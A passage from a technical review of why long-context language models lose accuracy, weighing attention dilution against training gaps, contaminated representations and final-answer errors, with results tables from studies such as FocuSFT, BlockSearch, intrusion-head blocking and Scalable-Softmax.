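| Reward for a correct answer | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| Reward for a correct answer and for using the helpful information | 40.8 | 33.4 |

Training the model to imitate examples made it worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to forgetting earlier skills. Training it with rewards helped, and rewarding it for identifying the helpful information helped slightly more. But the table has no scores for the same models without distractors, so part of the gain could reflect better general problem-solving. Lee and colleagues also didn't measure whether training widened the score margins, and the model could instead have learned to reject misleading text in its written reasoning.

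### FocuSFT and attention during training

Low attention on the target can itself slow learning. By the softmax formula, a small change in token j's score changes the head's output by

change in output = weight of j × (value of j − current output) × change in score

Other things being equal, the learning signal for the target's score is about a hundred times weaker when its attention weight is 0.001 than when it is 0.1. A model that gives the target very little attention during training therefore receives only a weak signal to attend to it more.

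In *FocuSFT*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tried to break this cycle. For each training example, they adjusted a small set of temporary parameters with two steps of training on the reply. They then trained the model with those parameters in place and discarded them afterwards. Tokens in the context could attend in both directions during both stages, but the finished model runs with ordinary causal attention.

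Pei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 agent transcripts of up to 4,096 tokens. The resulting model placed 41.4% of its attention on context content, compared with 13.5% after standard fine-tuning, and 0.06% on the first five tokens, compared with 30.1%. They call the original pattern attention dilution, by which they mean attention lost to sinks and positional bias, not the effect of adding tokens at fixed attention scores.

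Accuracy rose too. The table shows results on BABILong, which hides facts in long stories and asks questions that often require combining them.

| Context length (tokens) | Standard fine-tuning | FocuSFT |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 70.2% | 84.4% |
| 8,000 | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 16,000 | 47.4% | 57.6% |
| 32,000 | 33.2% | 42.8% |

FocuSFT did better than standard fine-tuning at every length, but its accuracy fell at least as steeply, dropping 41.6 points between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens compared with 37.0. The method therefore improved performance on the tasks without reducing the loss of accuracy in longer contexts. At 16,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 57% to 52% on questions about a single fact but rose from 37% to 67% on questions about the order of events. If the gains came from better retrieval alone, accuracy on single facts should have risen too.

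The attention figures are also weak evidence of what happened in these tests. They come from one 4,096-token transcript, averaged over all layers, with the two-way attention used in training. They cover all system prompts, user prompts and tool outputs, so they don't measure target attention. Pei and colleagues say two-way attention removes the sink, but training with it and without the temporary parameters gave a score of 65.4% at 4,000 tokens, below standard fine-tuning. Training with the temporary parameters and without two-way attention gave 82.4%, achieving most of the full method's gain. Those parameters are trained on the same reply that the model then trains on, so they could help in ways unrelated to attention.

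### Better training and larger document collections

BlockSearch, the document retriever described earlier, keeps every document within the same range of encoded distances from the query, so it can be tested without the effect of rare distances. Gollapudi and colleagues compared several ways to train it, always with 256 documents in context. One version numbered the documents in order, so the model never practised writing the higher numbers needed for a larger collection. Another gave them random codes. With 5,000 MS MARCO documents, the right document was among the model's top five answers for 7.8% of queries with ordered numbers and 29.2% with random codes.

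Adding a training step in which the model learned from its own partly written codes, including wrong ones, raised this to 38.2%. But with 10,000 documents, no version exceeded 1%. With better training, the collapse came at larger collections, but some of that gain came from the model writing codes more reliably and may be unrelated to attention.

A model trained on much longer contexts avoids the complete collapse. Gollapudi and colleagues tested MSA-4B, which is about seven times larger than BlockSearch, and a dense retriever built on BlockSearch's base model. The dense retriever turns the query and each document into separate vectors and picks the document whose vector is closest to the query's. The table shows how often each system's first answer was right.

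| System | MS MARCO, 500 documents | MS MARCO, 2,500 | MS MARCO, 10,000 | HotpotQA, 500 | HotpotQA, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 95.8% | 43.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| MSA-4B | 93.8% | 42.2% | 16.0% | 97.0% | 75.5% |
| Dense retriever | 95.5% | 52.8% | 20.2% | 99.0% | 79.5% |

Much of MSA-4B's fall from 93.8% to 16.0% on MS MARCO probably comes from the growing number of documents that resemble a good answer, so the fall doesn't show that long training fails to solve the problem. The dense retriever fell almost as far, and documents can't dilute one another there because it scores each one separately. On HotpotQA, MSA-4B and the dense retriever still answered most queries correctly with 10,000 documents, while BlockSearch failed almost completely.

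The difference between MSA-4B and BlockSearch also can't be attributed to training length alone, because MSA-4B is larger and uses sparse attention, which limits how many documents compete for attention. A fair comparison would require training BlockSearch itself on thousands of documents at once.

### Training and dilution can both be causes

A model learns its score margins in training, but the softmax formula makes the attention produced by a given margin depend on context length. Suppose training on 4,096-token contexts leads a model to score the target 10.5 nats above every other token, which gives the target 0.9 of the attention at that length. With the same margin, the target would get only 0.22 at 128,000 tokens and 0.04 at a million.

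Training on short contexts also does little to increase the margin, because a larger one barely lowers the loss. If we treat the loss, as a simplification, as the negative logarithm of the target's weight, raising the margin from 10.5 to 16 nats lowers it by about 0.1 at 4,096 tokens but by about 3.2 at a million. The training data explains why the margin stopped at 10.5, which is enough in a short context but fails in a long one because of dilution.

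The same reasoning applies to hard distractors. Gao and colleagues found that the margins over them in Llama-3.1-8B were only 2 to 3 nats. Training with similar passages could widen those margins, in which case the training and dilution explanations would both be right about the original errors.

Training can also cause errors that have nothing to do with dilution. A model may give a target a low score because it rarely saw targets at that distance in training, or it may find the right document and write the wrong code. So when a model improves after further training, researchers can't tell from the improvement which weakness the training fixed. To find out, they would have to measure margins in the same retrieval heads before and after training and check whether the change predicts which errors disappear.

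### What would show a limit that more data cannot remove?

A failure outside the training range is weak evidence of a permanent limit. BlockSearch's performance collapsed when it was given 39 times as many documents as it had seen in training, so better-suited training data might have helped. A convincing experiment would be to train one architecture on increasing amounts of data at the full test length, with hard distractors and answers in every position. If the model's margins stopped growing while it still failed on contexts like those in its training set, more data of that kind would be unlikely to help.

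The experiment would also need a system that succeeds on the same data, to show that the answers can be found. If changing only the attention formula or the size of the heads removed the plateau, the architecture would be the cause. If every design plateaued at the same accuracy, the documents might be too similar to tell apart.

Shengnan An and colleagues found a similar limit with a different mechanism. They used a fifth of their position-balanced data to train models whose heads could attend only to the latest 4,000 tokens. Performance still dropped sharply when the answer was farther away than that, while a model with full attention did well on the same amount of data. The restricted window caused the drop, and more examples were unlikely to fix it.

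No comparable experiment has established such a limit for dilution. Ghaffari and colleagues argue that a longer context window won't make a model robust if its design can't control the highest-scoring distractor. This gives reason to doubt that window size alone is enough, but better training could lower the distractor's score. The dispersion theorem does imply that any fixed model with bounded scores must eventually spread its attention too thinly. But GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% at finding one reply among eight similar ones in contexts of up to a million tokens, so for that task this point may lie beyond the lengths people now use.

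## Can a model find the target and still answer wrongly?

A model can attend strongly to the target and still answer wrongly. It might fail to combine the facts it has retrieved, copy a distractor's content alongside the target's, or favour the wrong answer in its last layers. Restoring attention would not correct these errors. They are hard to identify because researchers have to show that retrieval worked in the same run that produced the wrong answer.

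### Reciting a problem without solving it

Du and colleagues added up to 30,000 tokens of essays to problems and asked models to recite the problems. At the longest length, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, as many as with no added text. Yet its accuracy on these problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

At 30,000 tokens, Mistral-7B recited 99% of the variable lists exactly, but its accuracy at adding the variables had fallen from 68% to 2%. On the programming problems, its recitation rate rose from 81.5% to 91.0% while its accuracy fell from 34.8% to zero. Recitation got worse in some cases, such as MMLU, where Mistral's rate dropped from 97.4% to 68.5%.

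These figures show that the models can find the problem statement in a long context, but not that they found it while solving, because recitation and solving were separate runs with different prompts. Llama had to answer MMLU problems with an option number immediately after the prompt. When reciting, it wrote out the whole problem, and each word it wrote helped it find the next, much as the repeated phrase makes the river code easy to find.

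The instruction to choose the best option shares few words with the problem, so the target's score margin may be much smaller during solving than during recitation. Dilution could then cause wrong answers without impairing recitation. Measuring attention to the target during solving would test this, but Du and colleagues didn't do so. Their masking experiments are stronger evidence that dilution isn't the whole explanation, although masking may itself do some harm.

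The recitation prompts also told the models to answer the question. If a model recited the problem exactly and still answered wrongly, failure to find the problem would be an unlikely cause, since a perfect copy would come just before the answer. Du and colleagues don't report how accurate these answers were.

A model can also retrieve every fact it needs and fail to combine them. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) examined DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on problems that required adding two numerical facts. When the models got the sum wrong, both numbers were still recoverable from the residual stream, but their sum was almost absent. The study didn't test long contexts, but it suggests one way a model could recite a list of variables perfectly and still fail to add three of them.

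### Reciting first and solving afterwards

Du and colleagues used recitation as a remedy. The model first copies the relevant text out of the long context, then solves the problem from a new prompt that contains only this copy and the question. The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems with essays inserted.

| Added tokens | Solving directly | Reciting, then solving |
|---|---|---|
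| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| 7,500 | 43.4% | 66.7% |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

At 26,250 added tokens, the gain was 31.2 points. The method also gained 5.6 points with no added tokens, so a small part of the benefit is probably unrelated to length. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, the gains were at most 4 points on two question-answering tasks from RULER, in contexts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

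The remedy depends on the model reciting accurately. Du and colleagues left open models out of the RULER test because failures to retrieve the right documents directly lowered those models' scores.

The gain also doesn't show why the model answered wrongly in the long context. The second prompt removes the competing tokens, the distance between problem and question, and any effect of the essays on the model's other computations, so all of the explanations discussed so far predict an improvement. A more informative comparison would put the recited copy next to the question but leave the essays in place. If accuracy stayed low, the long context would be lowering it even with the target close to the question.

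### Probes that locate the target

In an earlier study, *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) looked inside models for signs that they had found the target. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from a model's internal vectors. The two tasks, both from *Lost in the Middle*, were finding a string's partner among 100 random pairs and answering a question from 30 documents.

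Lu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer to predict the target's place in the list, such as pair 57, from the vector at the prompt's last token. The probe multiplied the vector by one set of learned weights for each possible place and picked the place with the highest total. They then compared the best layer's probe with the model's own answers.

With the random strings, at least one layer's probe located the target almost perfectly, even when the model answered wrongly. With the documents, the best probe was right more often than the model wherever the target appeared. Lu and colleagues call this "know but don't tell".

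Probes located targets in the middle of the context at later layers than targets elsewhere. In prompts with 35 to 50 documents, the model also tended to answer less accurately when the best probe came from a later layer. This may be because a model that finds the target late has fewer layers left to use it, but a harder question could also delay retrieval and separately cause the error.

The probes predicted the target's location, but the model had to supply its content. A head might attend to the matching string, whose vector carries some trace of its place in the list, without any head copying the partner string. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that knowing where a document is differs from being able to cite from it. In the document task, the probes' higher average also doesn't show that they were right on the questions the model got wrong.

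### Why decodable information may go unused

A probe can detect a signal that is too weak for the rest of the model to use. Suppose one component of a head's output should be positive if the answer is yes and negative if it is no. The target's value is +1 for yes and −1 for no, but its attention weight is only 0.02. If the other text contributes 0.50, give or take 0.005, the component is about 0.52 for yes and 0.48 for no. A probe can tell these apart, but both are positive, so the rest of the model would read either one as yes.

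A probe trained on many examples can learn to split the cases at 0.50 and will almost always be right. Later layers that treat every positive number as a yes will give the same answer in every case. Dilution has caused the failure in this example, even though the probe can decode the right answer. A probe's success is therefore weaker evidence of adequate attention than it seems.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a similar counterexample for the model's last step. In it, a model chooses between answers A and B by comparing two output scores, the numbers it turns into probabilities. It always gives A a score of 0, and it gives B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model therefore always answers A, even though a probe of its final vector could identify every error. But B's output score also reveals the right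 answer, so the last step preserves the information and merely scores B too low for the model to choose it.

To check for lost information, they trained one decoder on the final vector and another on the output scores, using Pythia-1.4B on a task of matching names to values. On 193 errors, the first decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the second 18.1%, and the quality of their predictions did not clearly differ. This is a weak test because picking one of the six values in the prompt at random would score 16.7%, so neither decoder recovered much that the other could have missed.

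*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) reports more successful probes. Each prompt listed eight pairs of a name and a task, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one name. In 14 models with enough errors to measure, probes recovered the right task on about 32% of errors on average, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight. When the researchers changed only the name in the question, the probes' output usually changed too, so the probes weren't just picking up the last task in the list.

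They also used the probe to correct the model. When the probe's answer differed from the model's, they shifted the final token's vector in a middle or late layer away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. This correction did not use the right answers, and it raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 16.8 points on average. A random shift of the same size corrected far fewer errors, so the information the probe detected could change the output.

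However, the correction doesn't show what originally went wrong, because a push towards the right answer can make up for weak attention as well as for a mistake in later layers. The prompts were also at most a few hundred tokens long, and Ravulapalli and colleagues didn't measure attention to the target.

### Three other faults, and what they predict

Added text can cause a wrong answer in at least three ways besides reducing attention to the target. For each, the table lists the expected attention to the target in the heads that normally retrieve the answer.

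| Fault | What happens | Target attention in failed trials | What should correct the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated representations | Added text alters the vectors at the target, the question or the final token | Normal if only values change; lower if queries or keys change | Using vectors from a run without the added text |
| Wrong content written | Heads copy a distractor's content into the residual stream | Normal if other heads copy it; lower if the same heads do | Removing the distractor's values |
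| Wrong candidate chosen | The right answer reaches the final vector, but another answer gets a higher output score | The same as in successful trials | Changing the last layers or the final vector |

Low attention to the target is therefore compatible with contamination and with the wrong content, as well as with dilution. If models erred only by choosing the wrong candidate at the end, attention to the target would not predict errors among otherwise similar trials. It did predict them in Liu's river trials, at least when rivals were present. But in Gong's letter task, heads usually attended to the right letter when models missed a match two to four places back, so some failures seem to happen even when the model attends to the target.

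The faults can also occur together. A distractor could alter the question's vectors in an early layer, draw attention in a middle layer and receive a higher output score than the target. Researchers therefore have to intervene at separate points to find out which fault contributes most to the wrong answer.

### How an unrelated sentence lowers the right answer's score

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, traced what happens when irrelevant text comes before a question. In their running example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the output score of "Berlin" by 1.1. They studied five models, using irrelevant sentences of about 12 tokens and irrelevant paragraphs of about 100.

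One set of prompts asked for facts that the models had learned in training. Another asked them to supply the right name to complete a sentence about two people. These prompts did not test long-context retrieval, and the factual ones contained no target passage.

The researchers first examined the word "Germany", where feedforward layers add associated facts to the vector. The irrelevant text barely changed this process, so the model hadn't lost its information about Germany. The same layers also added associations to the vector at "Computers".

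Some attention heads then copied words from the irrelevant text to the final token. To confirm this, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the value at one of those words while keeping the attention weights fixed, and the heads' output shifted towards the new word. Other heads, in the middle layers, attended selectively to possible answers. They gave unrelated text about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for a correct answer stated in the prompt.

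The next experiment tested whether the middle layers nonetheless caused the lower score. The researchers kept the irrelevant text in the prompt. At the final token only, they replaced the output of every attention head in the middle third of the layers with that head's output from a run with the question alone. The table shows how much of the right answer's lost score this restored.

| Model | Score change, short text | Restored | Score change, long text | Restored |
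|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | 61% | −1.88 | 54% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | 57% | −1.57 | 60% |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | 90% | −1.23 | 71% |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | 41% | −1.72 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | no loss to restore | −0.48 | −6% |

In four of the models, the replacement recovered 41% to 90% of the drop in score. It didn't help Qwen with the long text, and the short text had raised Qwen's score even before the replacement.

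Kukreja and colleagues then left the outputs alone and blocked the same heads from attending from the final token to the irrelevant text. This raised the right answer's score by at most 0.17. Blocking removes the irrelevant tokens from the softmax denominator, so it should have reversed most of the loss if dilution in these heads had caused it.

The heads' outputs must therefore have changed mainly for some other reason. The words of the question come after the irrelevant text and can attend to it in every layer, so their vectors may already have changed before the middle heads use them. The final token's vector may have changed too, and either change would be contamination. Dilution could still have contributed in earlier layers or at other tokens, where the heads were not blocked.

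Length also had a limited effect. When the researchers varied the irrelevant text from 1 to 300 tokens, the loss stopped growing at about 50 tokens. If dilution were the main cause, the loss should have kept growing unless the later tokens had very low attention scores. But these texts were far too short to show what happens at 30,000 tokens.

### Blocking about ten heads

Restoring the middle heads' outputs is impractical because it requires a second run without the irrelevant text. When the added text contained the answer, restoring them also removed 33% to 87% of the text's benefit. Kukreja and colleagues therefore searched for a smaller set of heads, which they call intrusion heads. A head ranks highly if it attends to irrelevant text and its direct contribution to the right answer falls when that text is present. Most of these heads are in the last third of the layers, except in GPT-2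 XL, where half are.

These heads copied content from the irrelevant text that promoted unrelated words but barely lowered the right answer's score directly. The right answer lost support because the contributions from the question became weaker. This resembles dilution, but much of the attention that moved to the irrelevant text came from the first token, a common attention sink, and in Llama and Mistral nearly all of it did. Taking attention away from a sink has little effect on the answer, so the weaker contributions in those two models may be due more to altered vectors than to lost attention.

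To test a remedy, Kukreja and colleagues chose about ten intrusion heads per model, excluding heads that also help to retrieve answers, and blocked their attention to the context at the final token. This recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors across four tasks, which covered mathematics, questions that combine two Wikipedia passages, and medical abstracts. Blocking the top 20 heads without excluding those that help to retrieve answers recovered only 30%, presumably because some of them carried useful information.

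Blocking a head's access to some tokens removes those tokens' content from the head's output and increases the weight on everything else. If the blocked tokens had 25% of the head's attention, the remaining weights rise by a third. On factual prompts with the long irrelevant text, the two effects helped GPT-2 XL about equally. Removing the content raised the log-probability of the right answer by 0.16 nats, increasing the other weights raised it by 0.14, and doing both raised it by 0.28. In Llama, doing both lowered it by 0.02.

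The 57% therefore can't be attributed to dilution alone or to wrong content alone. It is good evidence that a small number of heads cause much of the drop in performance on these tasks. The experiments didn't test whether the same heads matter when a target is one sentence among 100,000 tokens, and the method needs someone to specify which tokens the heads should ignore.

Replacing the final token's entire vector with one from a run without distractors recovered 98% of the lost accuracy on average. This result is less informative than it seems because the replacement was inserted just before the last two layers, when it may already have contained most of the answer that the model would give without distractors.

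### Attention weights or values?

In *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) replaced attention weights and values separately to find out which matters more. The models had to follow a set of instructions, called a "skill" in the paper, while using a retrieved text that partly contradicted it. For example, the skill might require vegan cooking while the text describes a tiramisu made with eggs and mascarpone.

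Each task also had a version in which the retrieved text agreed with the skill. Nine models gave valid answers 26% of the time when the text conflicted with the skill, 78% when it restated the skill's requirements, and 73% when it added other compatible information. With no retrieved text, the rate was 33%. Most of the gap between conflicting and supportive text therefore arises because supportive text helps, since conflicting text lowered the rate by only about 7 points.

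In four open models, the researchers ran both versions and chose a point shortly after the answer began. They then repeated the conflicting run, each time replacing the attention values, the attention weights, or both with those from the supportive run. They measured how far each replacement moved the model's preference towards valid answers.

Replacing only the values achieved 65% to 83% of the effect of replacing both, compared with 9% to 15% for replacing only the weights. Values still had the larger effect when the researchers restricted the replacements to the retrieved text. Jiang and colleagues conclude that what the heads copy matters much more than where they attend.

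The design of the comparison partly guarantees that conclusion. The supportive text contains information that the conflicting text lacks, and new attention weights can't supply it. If a recipe lists only eggs and mascarpone, changing how much attention each word gets won't produce a vegan substitute. The two texts are also worded differently, so a weight from the supportive run may be applied to an unrelated word in the conflicting one.

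A long-context version could avoid much of this problem, because the target would be identical in the short and long inputs. Researchers could run the model on the long input with the target's values from the short one and, in a separate test, restore only the target's short-context attention weight. If restoring the values alone corrected the answer, the added text must have contaminated the target's representation, whereas if restoring the weight alone corrected it, lost attention would be the better explanation.

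Jiang and colleagues found signs that the conflict spreads beyond the retrieved text. They identified directions in the heads' outputs that distinguished conflicting from supportive runs, then removed them. Removing directions estimated from the rest of the prompt had four to six times as much effect as removing those estimated from the retrieved text. This fits contamination, in which tokens outside the retrieved text have absorbed some of the conflict. Intervening on the values and letting the model continue raised the rate of valid answers only modestly, by 5.9 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and 5.5 in Qwen3-14B.

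### Choosing the wrong answer at the end

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for a fault in the final choice. In one task, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", with filler after each, and then asks for KEY1. In the other, the prompt gives the same key several values in turn and asks for the first. The models chose from their whole vocabulary, but only about 50 words were possible answers.

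Karim and colleagues separated two kinds of error. In the first, the model's most likely next token, such as a punctuation mark, wasn't one of the possible answers. In the second, it was a possible answer but the wrong one. For the second kind, they trained a probe to recover the right word from the vector after the last layer. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B, where guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

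| Task and filler length (tokens) | Model's accuracy | Errors that gave a wrong candidate | Probe's accuracy on those errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys, 256 | 20.0% | 64% | 73.9% |
| Two keys, 512 | 0% | 97% | 39.0% |
| First value, 256 | 6.9% | 75% | 35.4% |
| First value, 512 | 0% | 99% | 12.4% |

In the two-key task at 256 tokens, the probe could recover the right word from most of the vectors that led to a wrong one, so the model had evidently retrieved something about the target. But the probe did much worse when the filler was twice as long, which suggests that less of the answer was reaching the final token. We would not expect this drop if the fault were only in the last step.

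The competing word was also unusually strong in these tests because the filler repeated it 12 times, which would make almost any model more likely to give it. When the filler was a single repeated token instead, nearly all of Qwen's errors at 512 tokens were of the other kind, where the model gave none of the possible answers. Qwen was also unusually vulnerable to the repetition. Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model tested, was still right 99.5% of the time on the two-key task at 256 tokens.

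Karim and colleagues also tried to locate the fault by copying the outputs of individual layers from a run with random filler, where the model answered correctly, into a run with the repeated rival, where it answered wrongly. Copying the outputs of some late attention layers increased the right answer's lead over its rival. Copying those of the last feedforward layers reduced that lead in Qwen and Gemma, and the researchers conclude that these layers corrupt the answer.

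This explanation of the errors is hard to accept. If the feedforward layers had caused them, replacing those layers' outputs with outputs from a successful run should have helped. Replacing the attention layers' outputs did help, which suggests that the fault occurred earlier, in what attention delivered to the final token.

Their remedy was to restate the right pair every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen's right answers on the two-key task from 0 to 399 out of 400. The model could therefore give the answer when it had a recent copy. The result doesn't explain why it failed without one, because a nearby copy simultaneously shortens the distance, adds target tokens to compete with the rival and strengthens the signal at the final step.

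Despite their title, Karim and colleagues don't report attention weights. If attention to the target was normal in the trials where the probe succeeded, the model probably went wrong when choosing its answer. If attention was very low, the probe may have recovered a trace of the target too weak to affect the answer. Telling these cases apart requires measuring attention, because some of BlockSearch's heads still ranked the target first in collections where the target supplied hardly any of the attention layer's output.

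## Does sharpening attention restore accuracy?

If dilution causes the errors, returning attention to the target should correct them. Researchers have tried this with several methods that change different parts of the attention calculation.

| Method | What it changes | Can it put the target ahead of a distractor that outscores it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower temperature | Multiplies every score by the same constant | No |
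| Scalable-Softmax | Multiplies every score by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input size | No |
| Learned sink | Adds a constant to the softmax denominator | No |
| Entmax | Gives exactly zero weight to tokens far below the top score | No |
| Routing | Lets later layers attend only to a shortlist of documents | Only if the distractor misses the shortlist |
| Query-only training | Adjusts the matrices that produce the queries | Yes |

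The last column holds for a single layer. Sharpening attention in an early layer can still change the scores in a later one, because the later layer then receives different vectors.

### What a sharper softmax can recover

Lowering the temperature multiplies every attention score by the same factor, β. As explained earlier, this can't correct a wrong ranking, but the target can gain weight even when it trails. As β increases,

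rate of change of log(target weight) = target's score − average score of all tokens, weighted by attention

so the target gains as long as it scores above that average. Take a target that scores 10, a rival that scores 10.35 and 32,000 weak tokens that score 0. Raising β from 1 to 1.2 lifts the target's weight from 0.26 to 0.37, because the weak tokens lose most of theirs. But the rival gains more, going from 0.37 to 0.56. At a β of 5, the weak tokens have nothing left to lose and the target is down to 0.15.

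When sharpening attention doesn't restore accuracy, the result is therefore hard to interpret. The head may have ranked a distractor first, the sharpening may have damaged something else, or lost attention may not have caused the errors.

### A lower temperature makes Llama worse

Gao and colleagues tried the simplest form of sharpening, lowering the attention temperature in Llama-3.1-8B from 1 to 0.9, which multiplies every score by 1.11. They tested the model on Natural Questions with a mixture of hard distractors and repeated filler. Accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors, although they had expected the target to gain attention and accuracy to rise.

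This change could give the target little extra attention. The earlier estimate put target attention at 0.10, using the margins measured in this model's retrieval heads and assuming that hard distractors made up a tenth of a 128,000-token context. A temperature of 0.9 would raise it only to 0.13. The target outscored the hard distractors in those heads by 2 to 3 nats on average, so a wrong ranking is not an obvious explanation for the failure, although a few tokens could still have outscored the target.

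Gao and colleagues argue that the model learned all its other computations at a temperature of 1, so changing the temperature disrupts them. This is plausible because some heads combine information from many tokens, and others put most of their weight on a sink when they have nothing to retrieve. Sharpening these heads could do harm even while the retrieval heads improve. The description of the experiment doesn't indicate that the change was limited to retrieval heads, and the paper doesn't report target attention at the lower temperature.

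The experiment provides good evidence that this crude change hurts Llama, but little evidence about whether restoring attention to the target would help. Gao and colleagues conclude that simple adjustments to a finished model can't solve the problem, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one model and one dataset. Hu and colleagues got the opposite result. Sharpening attention in their small full-attention model restored much of its retrieval ability.

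### Adapting the temperature to each head

A single temperature sharpens every head, including those that are already focused. Veličković and colleagues proposed setting each head's temperature from the entropy of its attention weights. Their formula leaves focused heads unchanged and sets the temperature to about 0.79 at an entropy of 1 nat and about 0.48 at 2 nats.

They derived the formula from cases where their one-head network had failed to give the largest item the highest score. For each case, they found the temperature that made a correct answer most likely. A temperature of zero would put all the weight on the top-scoring item, which in these cases is the wrong item.

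Sharpening attention produced small but statistically significant gains on the network's task, which was to report the class of the largest item in a set. Accuracy on sets of 1,024 items rose from 53.8% to 57.7%, the largest improvement at any size. On sets of 16,384, it rose from 12.4% to 14.0%. Since the network had scored 98.6% on sets of 16, sharpening recovered less than a tenth of the lost accuracy at either size. This may be because the largest values are closer together in larger sets, which makes a wrong ranking more likely.

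The formula also can't be extrapolated to very diffuse attention. At an entropy of 7 nats, the published coefficients give a negative temperature.

Veličković and colleagues then tested the formula on Gemma 2B, using 30 tasks that involve carrying out a standard algorithm, such as sorting a list. Adding the formula to the already trained model did not work well. They point out that a number in these tasks often spans several tokens, so a head that focuses on one token would miss part of it. When they fine-tuned Gemma with the formula, it did better on nearly all the tasks than a version fine-tuned without the formula.

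Fine-tuning lets the rest of the model adjust to sharper attention, which may be why fine-tuning succeeded and the direct change failed. But fine-tuning also makes the result harder to attribute to sharpening, because the two versions learned different queries and keys.

### Four changes to BlockSearch

BlockSearch, the retriever that collapses at 10,000 documents, offers a more direct comparison. Gollapudi and colleagues tested it with a learned sink, with Scalable-Softmax, with routing, and with both Scalable-Softmax and routing. The table shows how often the first answer was right for each version and for the dense retriever.

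| Version | MS MARCO, 2,500 documents | MS MARCO, 10,000 | HotpotQA, 10,000 | Natural Questions, 8,607 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 43.8% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned sink | 45.2% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Scalable-Softmax | 49.8% | 16.5% | 56.8% | 30.3% |
| Routing | 50.7% | 18.8% | 78.5% | 34.6% |
| Scalable-Softmax and routing | 50.0% | 20.5% | 72.5% | 34.3% |
| Dense retriever | 52.8% | 20.2% | 79.5% | 39.6% |

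The paper's text gives slightly different figures in three places. For 10,000 MS MARCO documents, it reports 17.8% with Scalable-Softmax and 20.0% with both changes, and for HotpotQA it reports 74.5% with both. Each test has 400 queries, so these discrepancies amount to two to eight queries and don't affect the conclusions.

Scalable-Softmax and routing close most of the gap to the dense retriever, while the sink closes almost none of it. The three successful versions perform too similarly on MS MARCO to rank.

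### Why the sink does so little

A learned sink adds exp(b) to a head's softmax denominator, where b is a learned constant, but adds no value vector. If Z is the original denominator, the sink multiplies every token's weight by Z / (Z + exp(b)). Gollapudi and colleagues prove that this is the same as scaling down the head's whole output. The target's share of that output stays the same, so a sink can reduce the output of a head that has found nothing relevant, but it can't help the head find the target.

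However, they switched the sink off for testing, so it influenced only what the model learned, and their 2.5% doesn't measure this effect. Switching the sink back on changed accuracy on MS MARCO by at most 0.3 points at any collection size.

### Large gains from a small rise in attention

Scalable-Softmax multiplies attention scores by s·log N, a logarithmic multiplier of the kind discussed earlier, where N is the number of documents and s is learned separately for each layer. The target keeps its weight however many documents there are if s times its unscaled lead over every distractor is above 1. With s at its starting value of 0.43, that lead must be above 2.3 nats.

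BlockSearch did not keep such a lead. The next table shows median target attention in the six retrieval heads of layer 19 and accuracy on MS MARCO.

| Documents | Target attention, unmodified | Accuracy | Target attention, Scalable-Softmax | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.823 | 95.8% | 0.915 | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.478 | 75.2% | 0.625 | 74.5% |
| 2,500 | 0.102 | 43.8% | 0.142 | 49.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.018 | 18.8% | 0.057 | 33.8% |
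| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.2% | 0.019 | 16.5% |

At 10,000 documents, Scalable-Softmax made target attention about eleven times as large but left it below 2%. Between 500 and 10,000 documents, the log ratio of target attention to all other attention still fell by 6.64 nats, nearly as much as in the unmodified model. As before, the larger number of documents accounts for less than half of the fall, so the target's score also fell relative to the other scores.

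A share of 0.019 may be enough because the model can still write the right code if no single wrong document contributes more than the target, even when the wrong documents together outweigh it. In a collection of 10,000, the average document gets 0.0001 of the attention, so the target gets about 190 times the average, compared with only about 18 times in the unmodified model.

Accuracy also relates to attention in much the same way in both versions. The scaled model with 10,000 documents and the unmodified model with 5,000 have almost the same target attention (0.019 and 0.018) and similar accuracy (16.5% and 18.8%). Interpolating between the unmodified model's results predicts the scaled model's accuracy at 2,500 and 5,000 documents to within about 2 points. This suggests that target attention, or something that moves closely with it, matters more than the size of the collection.

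One exception is at 1,000 documents, where attention rose from 0.478 to 0.625 but accuracy did not improve. The dense retriever also scored 75.2% there, so the remaining errors probably occur because some documents are hard to tell apart, and more attention wouldn't correct that.

### Was it the scaling or the training?

The scaled version is a separately trained model, so it may differ from the unmodified one in other ways. Results on the LIMIT benchmark suggest that it does. Each LIMIT document lists the things one person likes, and each query asks who likes a particular thing, such as Joshua trees. With 46 documents, where dilution should be slight, the scaled version scored 50.1%, compared with 35.4% for the unmodified one. With 10,000 documents, the scaled version's score fell to 1.3%, so scaling alone didn't prevent a collapse on unfamiliar material. Adding routing raised the score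 to 13.5%, above the dense retriever's 2.9%.

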